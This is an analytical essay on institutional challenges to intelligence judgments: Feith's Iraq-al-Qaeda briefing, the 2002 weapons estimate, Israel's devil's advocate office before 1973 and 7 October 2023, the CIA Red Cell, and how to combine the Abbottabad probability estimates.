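Accounts of the meeting with Tenet differ. He called the briefing useful at the time, but later told investigators that he had said so only to end the meeting politely. In his memoir he wrote that Shelton had announced an "open-and-shut case". Shelton (2007) denied this in *Iraq, al-Qaeda and Tenet's Equivocation* and recalled telling Tenet that secrecy on both sides made the full extent of the relationship hard to know.

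Tenet arranged for the two sides to debate their differences. On 20 August the two briefers from Feith's office met analysts from the CIA and other agencies who were finishing a paper on Iraqi support for terrorism. Feith's staff requested at least 32 changes, by Levin's count. The analysts made 16 and refused 14, and Levin could not determine what happened to the other two. The analysts' overall judgments stayed the same. They invited Shelton to write footnotes on the remaining disagreements, but she declined because she was working for a policy office.

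### The Inspector General's review and Feith's reply

The Pentagon's Inspector General examined the affair at the request of Levin and of Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities* (2007) is classified, but Thomas Gimble, the acting Inspector General, explained its findings at a public hearing. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), his staff interviewed 72 people and found that the work was lawful and that Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorised it.

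Gimble nevertheless called the work of Feith's office inappropriate, because the office had produced what amounted to intelligence assessments and had not clearly told senior officials where these departed from the agencies' consensus. He thought the briefers should have given the White House both sides. He did not object to the disagreement itself, and he took no position on who was right about Iraq. His evidence about the White House briefing was incomplete, because his staff had the slides but no record of what the briefers said, and they had not interviewed Hadley.

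Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reported that Feith called it "bizarre" to find authorised work inappropriate. His former office, by then under Eric Edelman, argued that the briefing was a draft critique of intelligence and that any policymaker is entitled to request one. The office also warned that the Inspector General's view would discourage officials from questioning the agencies.

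Feith's side had good evidence that questioning analysts was useful. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), members of both parties agreed that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's work on terrorism. Some analysts had gone back to their files and found information they had missed. Edelman's office also noted that Tenet had told Congress there was "solid reporting" of senior-level contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda over a decade, and that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in poisons and gases. The gap between the briefing and the CIA's public position was therefore smaller than Gimble implied. But Tenet had also warned that the sources varied in reliability, and the statements that Edelman's office quoted did not mention the Prague meeting.

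The office also argued, less convincingly, that listeners needed no warning because the briefing obviously differed from the agencies' view. Hadley and Libby surely knew that the CIA was more sceptical, but they could have known this without knowing that a DIA analyst had rejected more than half of the points behind the briefing.

Some people treated the office's work as more than a critique. In October 2003 Feith sent the Senate Intelligence Committee a summary of reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda. The summary soon leaked to the *Weekly Standard*. Vice President Cheney described it as a Pentagon assessment and recommended the magazine's article as "your best source of information". The CIA had asked Feith to correct the summary before he sent it to other committees. He had attributed one report to a well-placed source, although the information had reached the CIA third-hand through a foreign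 government. Levin found that Feith made some of the corrections but omitted several important ones.

### What later inquiries found

| Claim in the briefing | The agencies' view, 2002–03 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| More than a decade of numerous contacts | There were contacts, but less extensive ones | Several contacts were likely in the 1990s (Senate Intelligence Committee) |
| A "mature, symbiotic relationship" | Two wary parties trying to exploit each other | No evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" (9/11 Commission) |
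| Possible coordination on 11 September, based on the Prague meeting | No credible information that Iraq knew of the attacks in advance | The meeting did not take place (Gimble) |

The Senate committee judged in 2004 that the CIA had been reasonable to conclude that the contacts did not amount to a formal relationship. A review that the CIA itself published severely criticized the agencies' work on Iraq's weapons but called their analysis of the al-Qaeda links perceptive. The briefing therefore gave the White House a less accurate picture than the agencies had already supplied. It did get some neglected reports into the agencies' own paper, but these did not change the paper's conclusions.

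### The October 2002 weapons estimate

The NIE of October 2002, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, was far less accurate. The agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. Most of them also thought that it had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. *Case Study*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential WMD Commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found all of this wrong. The agencies got almost nothing right except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the United Nations' range limit.

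Much of the error went back to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. In 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether that period had already begun. A year later, the Rumsfeld Commission's estimate of "five years from a decision" left its readers with the same difficulty. By 2002 most agencies had concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, mainly because it was buying high-strength aluminium tubes.

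The commissioners criticised the analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons become a presumption, so that they began to require proof that it did *not*. They did not blame them for the suspicion itself. The analysts argued that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which enrich uranium. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence for centrifuges. But Iraq would have said the same thing in either case, so its statement was not evidence for either use.

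The tubes themselves were better evidence, because they had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Suppose an analyst first thought rockets and centrifuges equally likely, and thought Iraq would order exactly such tubes 90 per cent of the time if it wanted rockets and 10 per cent if it wanted centrifuges. After seeing the tubes, the analyst should have lowered the probability of centrifuges from 50 to 10 per cent.

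Another untested assumption was that an informant code-named Curveball was telling the truth. Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from him, and he had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports matched what they already believed. Serious doubts about him arose after the estimate appeared, but intelligence leaders did not pass them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the United Nations.

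The Senate committee attributed the failure largely to "group think" and found that managers had not used the formal procedures for challenging assumptions. On the tubes, Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) reports that the CIA had not invited the Energy Department's nuclear experts to take part. "We were trying to prove some things," one CIA analyst told the investigators. They thought managers should have played devil's advocate. The Arms Control Association complained that the drafters appeared to treat some of the dissents as trivial.

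One episode from the Senate inquiry suggests that the contrary evidence had received little attention. In late October 2003 the committee's staff asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted their conclusions on Iraq. In early November the agencies replied that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting their conclusions. They delivered the contradictory material in late November.

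A good challenger probably could not have shown that Iraq had no weapons. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt the programmes and destroy the stocks, and the WMD Commission thought doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked. But a challenger could have discovered that the claim about the laboratories depended on one informant and the nuclear judgment largely on the tubes. If the analysts had acknowledged this in their estimate, they would still have been wrong about the weapons, but much less certain.

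### Why one challenge happened and the other did not

The two cases differed most obviously in whether senior officials wanted the analysis challenged. Wolfowitz had written to Rumsfeld on 17 September 2001 that the odds of Saddam being behind the attacks were "far more" than one in ten. He chose who would reread the intelligence, and his office sent the result to the White House. No official of similar rank is known to have asked for the best case that Iraq had disarmed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the weapons estimate, but the absence of pressure does not mean that anyone asked analysts for the opposite view.

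A sponsor with strong opinions can still commission useful work. In the same memo, Wolfowitz argued that even a 10 per cent chance of Saddam's involvement would justify giving that threat the highest priority, so he did not need the CIA to raise its estimate. He could have accepted that the link was unlikely and argued openly that the stakes were high enough to act. The president could then have weighed the danger against the consequences of a war.

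It also mattered that the only organised challenge pushed towards more alarm. The agencies were alarmed about weapons but cautious about al-Qaeda, and they did better on al-Qaeda, where they kept the burden of proof on those who claimed a threat. Shelton and her colleagues wanted a lower standard of evidence for links to al-Qaeda, while the weapons analysts had already lowered theirs. Someone challenging the weapons estimate could usefully have asked what positive evidence remained if Iraq's past behaviour and its denials were set aside.

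Review by people who knew the sources made the clearest difference. On 20 August the briefers from Feith's office argued with specialists, who accepted half of their requests but kept their own conclusions. Four weeks later the briefers presented much the same case to Hadley and Libby but left out the specialists' objections. The weapons estimate went through the agencies' normal coordination, but that did not make up for the Energy Department's experts being absent when the CIA tested its theory of the tubes. In 2004 Congress required alternative analysis by law, but the law could not ensure that challengers would attack the right conclusion.

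## Israel's devil's advocate office, from the 1973 war to 7 October 2023

Israel had kept a permanent office for alternative analysis for about thirty years when Congress required the practice in 2004. Israeli military intelligence created the office after failing to foresee the war of October 1973. Military intelligence also failed to foresee Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023, although the head of the office reportedly disputed its view of Hamas four times in the preceding weeks.

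### The assumption of 1973

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence, much like the CIA, assumed that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it could neutralise the Israeli air force. The assumption had a sound basis. *Between Two Failures* (Uri Bar-Joseph, 2025), which compares 1973 with 2023, recounts that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reported that Egypt's generals would not fight unless they could stop Israeli aircraft from halting their attack. Bombing Israeli airbases could have achieved this, but Egypt had no suitable long-range aircraft.

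In late October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that he would not wait for more weapons. His anti-aircraft missiles along the Suez Canal could protect a crossing but not an advance deep into Sinai. The Mossad obtained a record of the meeting at which Sadat ordered preparations for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and Yona Bandman, who ran its Egyptian branch, still refused to accept that Egypt would attack without more aircraft.

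They then had to explain away one report after another. In April 1973 excellent sources warned of an attack in mid-May. None came, and the false alarm strengthened the analysts' faith in their assumption. It should not have, because the Mossad's best source had reported in late April that Egypt was postponing the war at Syria's request, which explained why May was quiet.

In September analysts attributed a Syrian build-up to a wish for revenge for 12 fighter jets that Israel had shot down in one battle. They took the Egyptian build-up at the canal for an exercise. When some of the signs did not fit an exercise, they suggested that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. Any of these explanations could have been right, but needing so many should have made the analysts doubt the assumption they were protecting.

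Bar-Joseph found that several branch heads thought war was coming, and that Albert Sudai, a section head under Bandman, spent the last week arguing so in every forum he could. Zeira told ministers that war was not in prospect and did not mention the disagreement. On 5 October he also delayed an intercepted cable reporting that Egypt and Syria had told Moscow they were about to attack. Israel therefore had authentic dissent in 1973, but the dissenters had no reliable way to reach the cabinet.

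The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. It heard 58 witnesses over 140 sessions and issued an interim report on 1 April 1974, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The commission recommended dismissing the army's chief of staff, as well as Zeira and his deputy, who ran the research department, according to yom-kippur-1973.info's *The Agranat Commission*. *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a Hebrew history of the review office, traces three organisational changes to the war and the commission's conclusions: the office itself, a special type of paper for recording dissenting opinions, and competition between the research arms of several agencies. Before the war, the Mossad had only collected intelligence, and military intelligence alone had produced national assessments.

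### How the office works

The office is formally the review department of military intelligence. Its nickname, "ipcha mistabra", is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". It is small, and colonels have headed it. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a book review by Kobi Michael for the Israeli research institute INSS, notes that Tamir Hayman, who led military intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the office a civilian body.

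The devil's advocate office can send papers to readers outside the directorate, including political leaders. Its staff learn a great deal by sitting in on analysts' discussions, and Sternberg and colleagues warn that they may lose this access if they surprise the analysts with hostile papers. But cooperating closely with the analysts may make it awkward to say anything harsh.

A decision maker may ask the office to challenge an assessment, or the staff may choose one themselves, sometimes piecing together an unwritten assessment from briefings and meetings. They also borrow arguments from the press, academics and foreign diplomats. The office cannot cover everything, and if it criticises one subject too often, analysts stop believing that it is fair. If it publishes too little, people forget that it exists.

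Once it has a target, the office can approach it in four ways.

| Approach | What the office writes | Does it believe the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A full case for the opposite conclusion, ignoring contrary evidence | Not necessarily |
| Shadow assessment | Its own judgment from all the evidence | Yes |
| Alternative thinking | Questions that the analysts have not asked | It may have no conclusion yet |
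| Peer review | The strengths, weaknesses and unclear points of the existing argument | It need not take a side |

A devil's advocacy paper must open with a short statement of the prevailing view. This is hard because analysts often write sentences that cannot be wrong, such as that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. Sternberg and colleagues give a clearer example, that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer. The office would then argue that Hamas does intend to start one.

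A review by Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior intelligence officer, is closer to a shadow assessment. After the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000, the heads of military intelligence held that Yasser Arafat had started it deliberately. Ben-Ari spent about a month alone in a room with all the intelligence on the question. He found no order from Arafat and concluded that the official view was unfounded. Sternberg and colleagues leave open whether Arafat gave no order or the agencies failed to collect it.

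They object to judging the office by how often it is right. They argue that if such a small department were regularly more accurate than the research division, the army should replace the division with it. They think the office's value lies in making analysts compete and defend their assumptions. That is a reasonable aim, but the office could claim to have met it whatever happened. A fairer test would be whether analysts checked or changed anything after a challenge.

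### What the office wrote in September 2023

The main account of the office's warnings is a letter its head wrote on 3 December 2023, after the attack. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises its report. The unnamed officer said he had circulated notes on 21 and 26 September disputing the assessment that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He made the same argument at an annual strategic review on 26 September and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

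He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, the officer did not mention an invasion, a date or a method of attack. An Israeli official could have read "confrontation" as another exchange of rockets and air strikes. In his notes, the officer challenged the right assumption, but he warned of a broader danger rather than the attack that came.

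The officer wrote that the notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". That doesn't show who read them, and the report mentions no reply. He also had an interest in showing that he had done his job, though an inquiry with access to the files could easily check his dates. Bar-Joseph, by contrast, says that, as far as is known, nobody of middle or senior rank challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. If the letter is accurate, that claim is too broad, perhaps because Bar-Joseph did not count someone whose job was to object.

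About two weeks before the attack, by contrast, the Mossad issued a paper judging that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not want a military confrontation, Israel National News reported. The Mossad replied that the division of responsibilities among the agencies had been fixed in 2005. The post-1973 competition between agencies had produced a second opinion that agreed with the first.

### Warnings from other analysts

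Several lower-ranking people warned of something much closer to what happened. In 2018 and 2022, Israel obtained versions of a Hamas plan for a large ground assault, which it named "Jericho Wall". About two months before the attack, an intelligence staff officer in the army's Gaza Division noticed that Hamas's exercises resembled the plan. According to Bar-Joseph, the division's intelligence chief called the scenario "pompous" and did not raise it when the chief of staff visited. A headline in Ynetnews' *IDF Military Intelligence* about the army's inquiry reported that the chief of staff had known nothing of the plan.

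A sergeant known as "V" in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, also wrote repeatedly about the exercises. One lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to IDA, a US defence research institute. Shortly before the attack, V wrote again to the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and others, saying that the plan no longer existed only on paper. Accounts differ on how her colleagues responded. Lawfare describes three warnings over six months and similar reports from young women who watched the border. But Business Insider, citing Channel 12, reported that V's colleagues did not ignore her and gathered intelligence on a further exercise.

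On 19 September, two days before the review office's first note, an army document warned of a major raid in which Hamas would take 200 to 250 hostages. On 7 October, Hamas took 251. The Media Line's *IDF Ignored Warning of Hamas Attack Weeks Before October 7* traced the document's contents to Unit 8200, while JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan to take 200 hostages* attributed the compilation to the Gaza Division. The head of the review office was explaining why Hamas might want to fight soon, and the army document described how it would do so. A paper that combined the two would have been harder to dismiss than either alone. A former head of the office, cited in The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*, holds that strategic warning must draw on all the sources together instead of selected raw reports.

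In inquiries published in February 2025, the army found failures at every level. Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times in 2022 and 2023, but Israel learned of this only from documents and prisoners captured during the war. The Jerusalem Post reported that intelligence officials thought the main failure was that nobody in the army, the Shin Bet security service or the government had seriously considered such an invasion.

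Specialists still dispute what went wrong. Bar-Joseph thinks that 1973 was a failure of judgment, whereas 2023 was fundamentally a failure of collection, because Israel never learned that Hamas had decided to carry out its plan. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired brigadier general, argues in *The Perfect Storm That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October* that Israel had the information, but a false assumption kept officials from grasping what it meant. The dispute matters for the review office because it can question assumptions but can't collect missing intelligence. Bar-Joseph is probably right that Israel didn't know Hamas had decided to attack, or when it would. Kuperwasser better explains why the army didn't guard the border more heavily despite a captured plan and exercises that matched it.

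### Why the challenge had so little effect

Readers may have discounted the notes because dissent was the office's job. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a former head of the office, recalled in the history by Sternberg and colleagues that it was far better at analysing than at persuading. Its arguments rested on hypotheses, and opponents used this against it in discussions. Some discounting is rational when the office is playing devil's advocate, because it would write the same note whatever it believed. In laboratory studies, groups have sometimes responded less to an assigned critic than to a sincere one. The officer made his case four times in a week, which suggests he meant it, but a busy minister could not be expected to infer that. The office could easily fix this by marking each paper as an exercise or as its own view. Still, there is no direct evidence of how the recipients judged these notes.

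The office may also have shared some of its colleagues' assumptions, though plainly not the belief that Hamas was deterred. Officials also believed that Hamas could at most seize a village or two, and that Israel's technical surveillance would give warning of anything larger. The quoted passages challenge neither belief. The method may be partly responsible, since reversing "Hamas does not want a confrontation" gives "Hamas wants a confrontation", which does not address how large it would be. An assumption that nobody has written down is hard to reverse. The office's alternative thinking is meant to find such assumptions, and would have been more useful in 2023 than devil's advocacy.

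The best-supported explanation is that the office could not force anyone to answer. It could send notes and speak at meetings, but no account of September 2023 describes an analyst who had to reply or a commander who had to take precautions. INSS reports that Sternberg and colleagues found the office more effective when the head of military intelligence trusts its chief. The office was set up to guard against another Zeira, but it depends on the goodwill of whoever holds his former job.

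Authority matters because a person who has it can order a precaution against an unlikely disaster without first winning the argument about probability. On 24 September 1973 the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, heard at a general staff meeting that Syrian reinforcements threatened Israeli villages on the Golan Heights. Military intelligence thought war unlikely, but Dayan replied that losing even two or three villages would be an unprecedented catastrophe, and the army began to reinforce the area at once. When Syria attacked, 188 tanks were there instead of the usual 77.

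Nobody did the same for the villages near Gaza. Hours before the attack, Hamas began using Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet had planted with it to warn of a ground assault. Bar-Joseph notes that neither the chief of staff nor the regional or divisional commander put the troops on alert.

Some of the resistance came from above the army. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. Jones and Geist Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, found that the agencies deferred to mistaken assumptions in the prime minister's office. In Bar-Joseph's view, Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to keep Hamas in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority. Accepting the devil's advocate office's notes would have required him to question his own policy as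 well as an intelligence estimate.

But Netanyahu had also received warnings from people who were not professional dissenters. In July 2023 the head of the Shin Bet gave him a strategic warning of war by telephone, saying that Israel's enemies saw weakness in its quarrel over judicial reform. Military intelligence sent him four letters with similar warnings between March and July, but did not change its own assessment of Gaza. Officials who already had several general warnings may have had little use for another that did not specify a place to defend.

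### The case for a stronger office

Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that many people, including past heads of research, doubt the office's value. They argue that a culture of review requires an institution of review, because analysts build their identity on their intellect and so protect their conclusions and rarely look for their own blind spots. V's experience suggests that relying on a few brave individuals is no substitute. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, Claver makes a similar case for the permanent devil's advocate there, and adds that the role now requires enough technical skill to review data-driven systems.

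Defenders of the office can also say that surprise is very hard to prevent. An INSS article from September 2024 claims that every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who suspects detection may call off the attempt, which is then not counted. Still, one catastrophe cannot show whether the office improved hundreds of lesser judgments.

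Reformers disagree about where to place a stronger office. Sternberg and colleagues ask whether it should move to the national level and have its powers set in law. That would make it independent of the head of military intelligence, whose directorate still dominates national analysis, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025). But an earlier attempt at a body for all the agencies failed, and a national office would be further from the analysts whose work it has to know. Kuperwasser wants Israel to rethink the make-up and training of research teams as well as the review process.

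A right to a written answer would address the weakness seen in 2023 more directly. Analysts could still reject a challenge, but they would have to state what evidence would change their minds and who was looking for it. To reply honestly on 21 September, they would have had to deal with Hamas's exercises and the army document on hostage-taking issued two days earlier.

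## The CIA Red Cell and the second opinions on the bin Laden compound

Like Israel's devil's advocate office, the CIA's Red Cell began after a surprise attack. Around midnight on 12 September 2001, George Tenet told two senior colleagues that he wanted a group to tell him things others did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Its best-known papers mostly explore what could happen. In 2011, however, the agencies had to estimate the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama's advisers gave him several different figures, and he complained that they had left him more confused.

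### The Red Cell and its papers

Micah Zenko, who studied red teams at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, describes the Red Cell's founding in an article excerpted on the blog Isegoria. The CIA had done very little alternative analysis of terrorism before the September 11 attacks. Its inspector general later found only one example from one group in the Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts said they had not had the luxury of doing alternative analysis.

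The Red Cell started with six or seven people, including a National Security Agency analyst and a CIA case officer, but only one Middle East specialist and no terrorism experts. At an event for his book, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Zenko explained this choice by saying that experts know a subject in detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing it. The drawback is that newcomers cannot easily tell which of their ideas the evidence already rules out. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early group was "way too masculine and way too white" and so lacked perspectives from the developing world. If she was right, its members may have been prone to the same mirror-imaging as their colleagues when they tried to think like bin Laden.

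The early papers were three pages long and carried a distinctive stamp that identified them as the Red Cell's. One was titled "The View from Usama's Cave". Another speculated about how bin Laden might try to sink the US economy. These were possibility estimates. Philip Mudd, then a senior manager in the Counterterrorism Center, did not object to what the group wrote, but he always asked what exactly the group wanted him to do about it. The question was fair, because nobody can guard against every plot a clever analyst can imagine.

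The best-known Red Cell paper is a leaked CIA memo, *Afghanistan* (2010), written just after the Dutch government collapsed in a dispute over its troops there. The Red Cell warned that France and Germany might be wrong to count on public apathy about the war. About 80 per cent of people polled in each country opposed sending more troops, but hardly anyone considered Afghanistan the most urgent national issue. The Red Cell thought this indifference could turn into hostility if the summer's fighting killed more soldiers or civilians. The memo usefully challenged the assumption that apathy would last and clearly stated what could end it, but it gave no probability.

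Most of the memo, however, was about how to win those voters over. It suggested telling the French about the Taliban's threat to girls' education and telling the Germans that defeat could bring them terrorism, opium and refugees. Some of the evidence was thin. When pollsters reminded people that Obama himself had asked for more troops, support rose from 4 to 15 per cent in France and from 7 to 13 per cent in Germany, which still left large majorities unpersuaded. By this time the Red Cell was consulting outside its own ranks, and for this memo it spoke to experts on public opinion and strategic communication. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, another memo made public, dated 5 February 2010, considered the consequences if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism".

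Public evidence of the Red Cell's effect comes mainly from testimony. Peter Clement, a former senior manager of CIA analysis, wrote in 2021 that the Red Cell was still challenging assumptions and had expanded from terrorism to most regions and issues. Zenko said it had great appeal inside the agencies. He also said the CIA tried to time its papers to the president's schedule, because officials ignore even a clever paper if they aren't worried about the problem it covers. Richard Haass, who ran the council and had worked at the State Department after the attacks, was less sure of its effect. He suspected that the name made it easy to dismiss its writers as people paid to be contrary. Zenko agreed that readers get used to a group that always thinks differently. The Red Cell's survival for two decades suggests that successive CIA directors found it worth having, but does not show that it made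 any estimate more accurate.

### The 2004 law and the office that carries it out

In 2004, Congress went further than Tenet by making alternative analysis a legal duty, in the same law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence.

Section 1017 of the U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the director 180 days to set up a process and make a person or body responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". The law does not define "appropriate" or oblige anyone to answer a challenge. It required one report to Congress on how the director had carried out the section.

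Another section, which may have more force, requires regular reviews of finished intelligence papers by someone who had no part in writing them. The reviewer should check whether the analysts used all the available sources, expressed their uncertainty properly and included alternative analyses where appropriate. The law also provides for a yearly survey of analysts about objectivity, and for an official who hears complaints of political bias from analysts in the director's office. But it does not require the reviewer to compare old judgments with what later happened, so an agency could meet every requirement without learning whether its estimates were improving.

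All these provisions were still in the law in December 2025, but the office responsible for them has since lost many staff. Lynch (2026) reported in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* that hundreds of people were fired, took early retirement or returned to their home agencies under Tulsi Gabbard and then acting director Bill Pulte. In June 2026 the cuts reached an important coordination function, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*. On 28 July Pulte announced that he had cut the staff by 30 per cent, hours before the Senate voted on his successor, Jay Clayton.

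By November Clayton was asking some of the departed staff to return, starting with those on loan from other agencies. They matter for alternative analysis because they know how their own agencies read the evidence and where the agencies disagree. It is not publicly clear how many people now work on the duties in the 2004 law. Clayton has also had other demands on his time, since in late November he was due to take charge of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

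### The probabilities for Abbottabad

American intelligence officers found the compound by following a man they believed had been bin Laden's courier. He had told someone on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". This probably meant he was working for al-Qaeda again, but the analysts could have misunderstood him. Several other clues pointed to bin Laden, though much of the evidence also fitted another terrorist leader, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

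In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser collected the figures that Obama heard in the spring of 2011.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there | Reason for caution about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95 per cent | May have been too attached to the team's own evidence |
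| Most of those present | About 80 per cent | None reported |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60 per cent | Influenced by the mistakes over Iraq's weapons |
| A "Red Team" that reviewed the case | 40 per cent, or 30 in some accounts | Had instructions to be sceptical |

Analysts who were new to the case did the review late in the process. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes, the Red Cell produced alternative analyses before the raid, but Friedman and Zeckhauser do not identify the "Red Team" they describe as the Red Cell.

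Obama said his advisers were giving him probabilities that "disguised uncertainty" instead of more useful information. He concluded that the odds that bin Laden was in the compound were about even.

### How to combine the estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that several estimates of a probability always imply a single estimate. They imagine two urns that look identical, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent. A player who draws a marble from an urn picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of getting a red one (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6). Likewise, an official who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally credible should act as if the chance were 60 per cent. If the higher estimate seems twice as credible, the answer rises to 67 per cent.

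The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent is 69 per cent, well above even odds. Friedman told an interviewer, in a broadcast carried by WUSF (2014), that Obama had implicitly given most weight to the least credible estimates by calling it a coin toss. Even 69 per cent may be too low as a summary of the group's views, because it counts each figure once, although most people estimated about 80 per cent, and gives full weight to the Red Team's 40 per cent. Halving the weight of the Red Team's figure raises the average to 73 per cent, and leaving it out raises it to 78.

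Obama's answer can still be defended. Averaging removes some of the differences between individual estimates but none of the errors they share, and in 2002 most of the agencies had been wrong together about Iraq. Suppose Obama saw a 30 per cent chance that the whole case rested on some mistake, such as following the wrong man, and thought that bin Laden would then have only a 5 per cent chance of being there. If he otherwise accepted the average of 69 per cent, his own estimate should have been 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.05, or almost exactly 50 per cent. But Morell had already lowered his figure because of Iraq, and the Red Team had been told to doubt the evidence, so if Obama subtracted more for the same reason, he would have been counting it twice. He may simply have chosen the middle, as people often do when a question is complicated. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite research in which intelligence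 forecasts of 50 per cent were especially inaccurate.

Averaging is right only if the analysts have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. Someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent signs of an attack, the combined chance is about 84 per cent, not the average of 35 per cent. In odds, the first analyst's estimate is 3 to 7, the second's is 2 to 3, and their shared starting point is 1 to 19. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 5.4 to 1. Differences in evidence were probably a small problem for the Abbottabad estimates, since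 Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and differed because of past experience.

### Why the method changes the decision

Obama had to decide whether to send in troops, and the method of combining the estimates could have determined his answer. In an invented scoring system, a raid that finds bin Laden scores 100 points, and doing nothing scores zero. A raid on the wrong house loses 80 or 150 points, depending on how much the president fears casualties and a crisis with Pakistan. The expected value of a raid is the chance of success times 100, minus the chance of failure times the points lost.

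| Method | Probability | Value of a raid if a mistake costs 80 | Value of a raid if a mistake costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the estimates | 69 per cent | +44: raid | +22: raid |
| Call it a coin toss | 50 per cent | +10: raid | −25: do not raid |
| Take the lowest figure | 40 per cent | −8: do not raid | −50: do not raid |

If a mistake loses 80 points, a raid is worthwhile at any probability above 44 per cent, so only the president who takes the lowest figure holds back. If it loses 150, the threshold is 60 per cent and only the president who averages the figures goes ahead. Obama ordered the raid although he thought the odds were even. If he acted on that figure, he must have thought the gain from a success was larger than the loss from a mistake, and he would also have ordered the raid at 69 per cent.

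Obama had reason to fear failure because he knew, as Kay notes in *The Point Of Probabilities*, that a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran may have lost Jimmy Carter a second term. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such fears should count when weighing the consequences of a mistake and should not lower the probability. An adviser who lowers an estimate from 70 to 50 per cent out of caution, and gives it to a president who is also cautious, counts caution twice without telling anyone. Caution also lowers the estimated probability that bin Laden has been found but raises the estimated probability that terrorists are about to attack.

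### When to wait for more evidence

Obama could also have waited, but bin Laden might have discovered that he was being watched and fled. Analysts usually describe their confidence as low, medium or high, which does not help a president decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report an estimate's "responsiveness" instead, meaning how much it might change, and how soon, if the agencies collected more intelligence.

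For example, analysts might put the chance at 70 per cent and expect another month to move it no further than 60 or 80. Or they might start at 70 per cent but expect a 35 per cent chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15 per cent chance of ruling him out and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing. If a mistaken raid loses 150 points, raiding now has an expected value of 25 points in both cases. In the first case, waiting adds nothing, because the president would raid at any of the three figures. In the second, waiting raises the expected value to 47.5 points, because he can call off the raid if analysts rule bin Laden out. He should then wait unless the risk of losing bin Laden during the month is more than about 47 per cent. By April 2011 the agencies seem to have tried almost every way of learning more, which was a good reason to act even if nobody had high confidence.

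### What the sceptical review added

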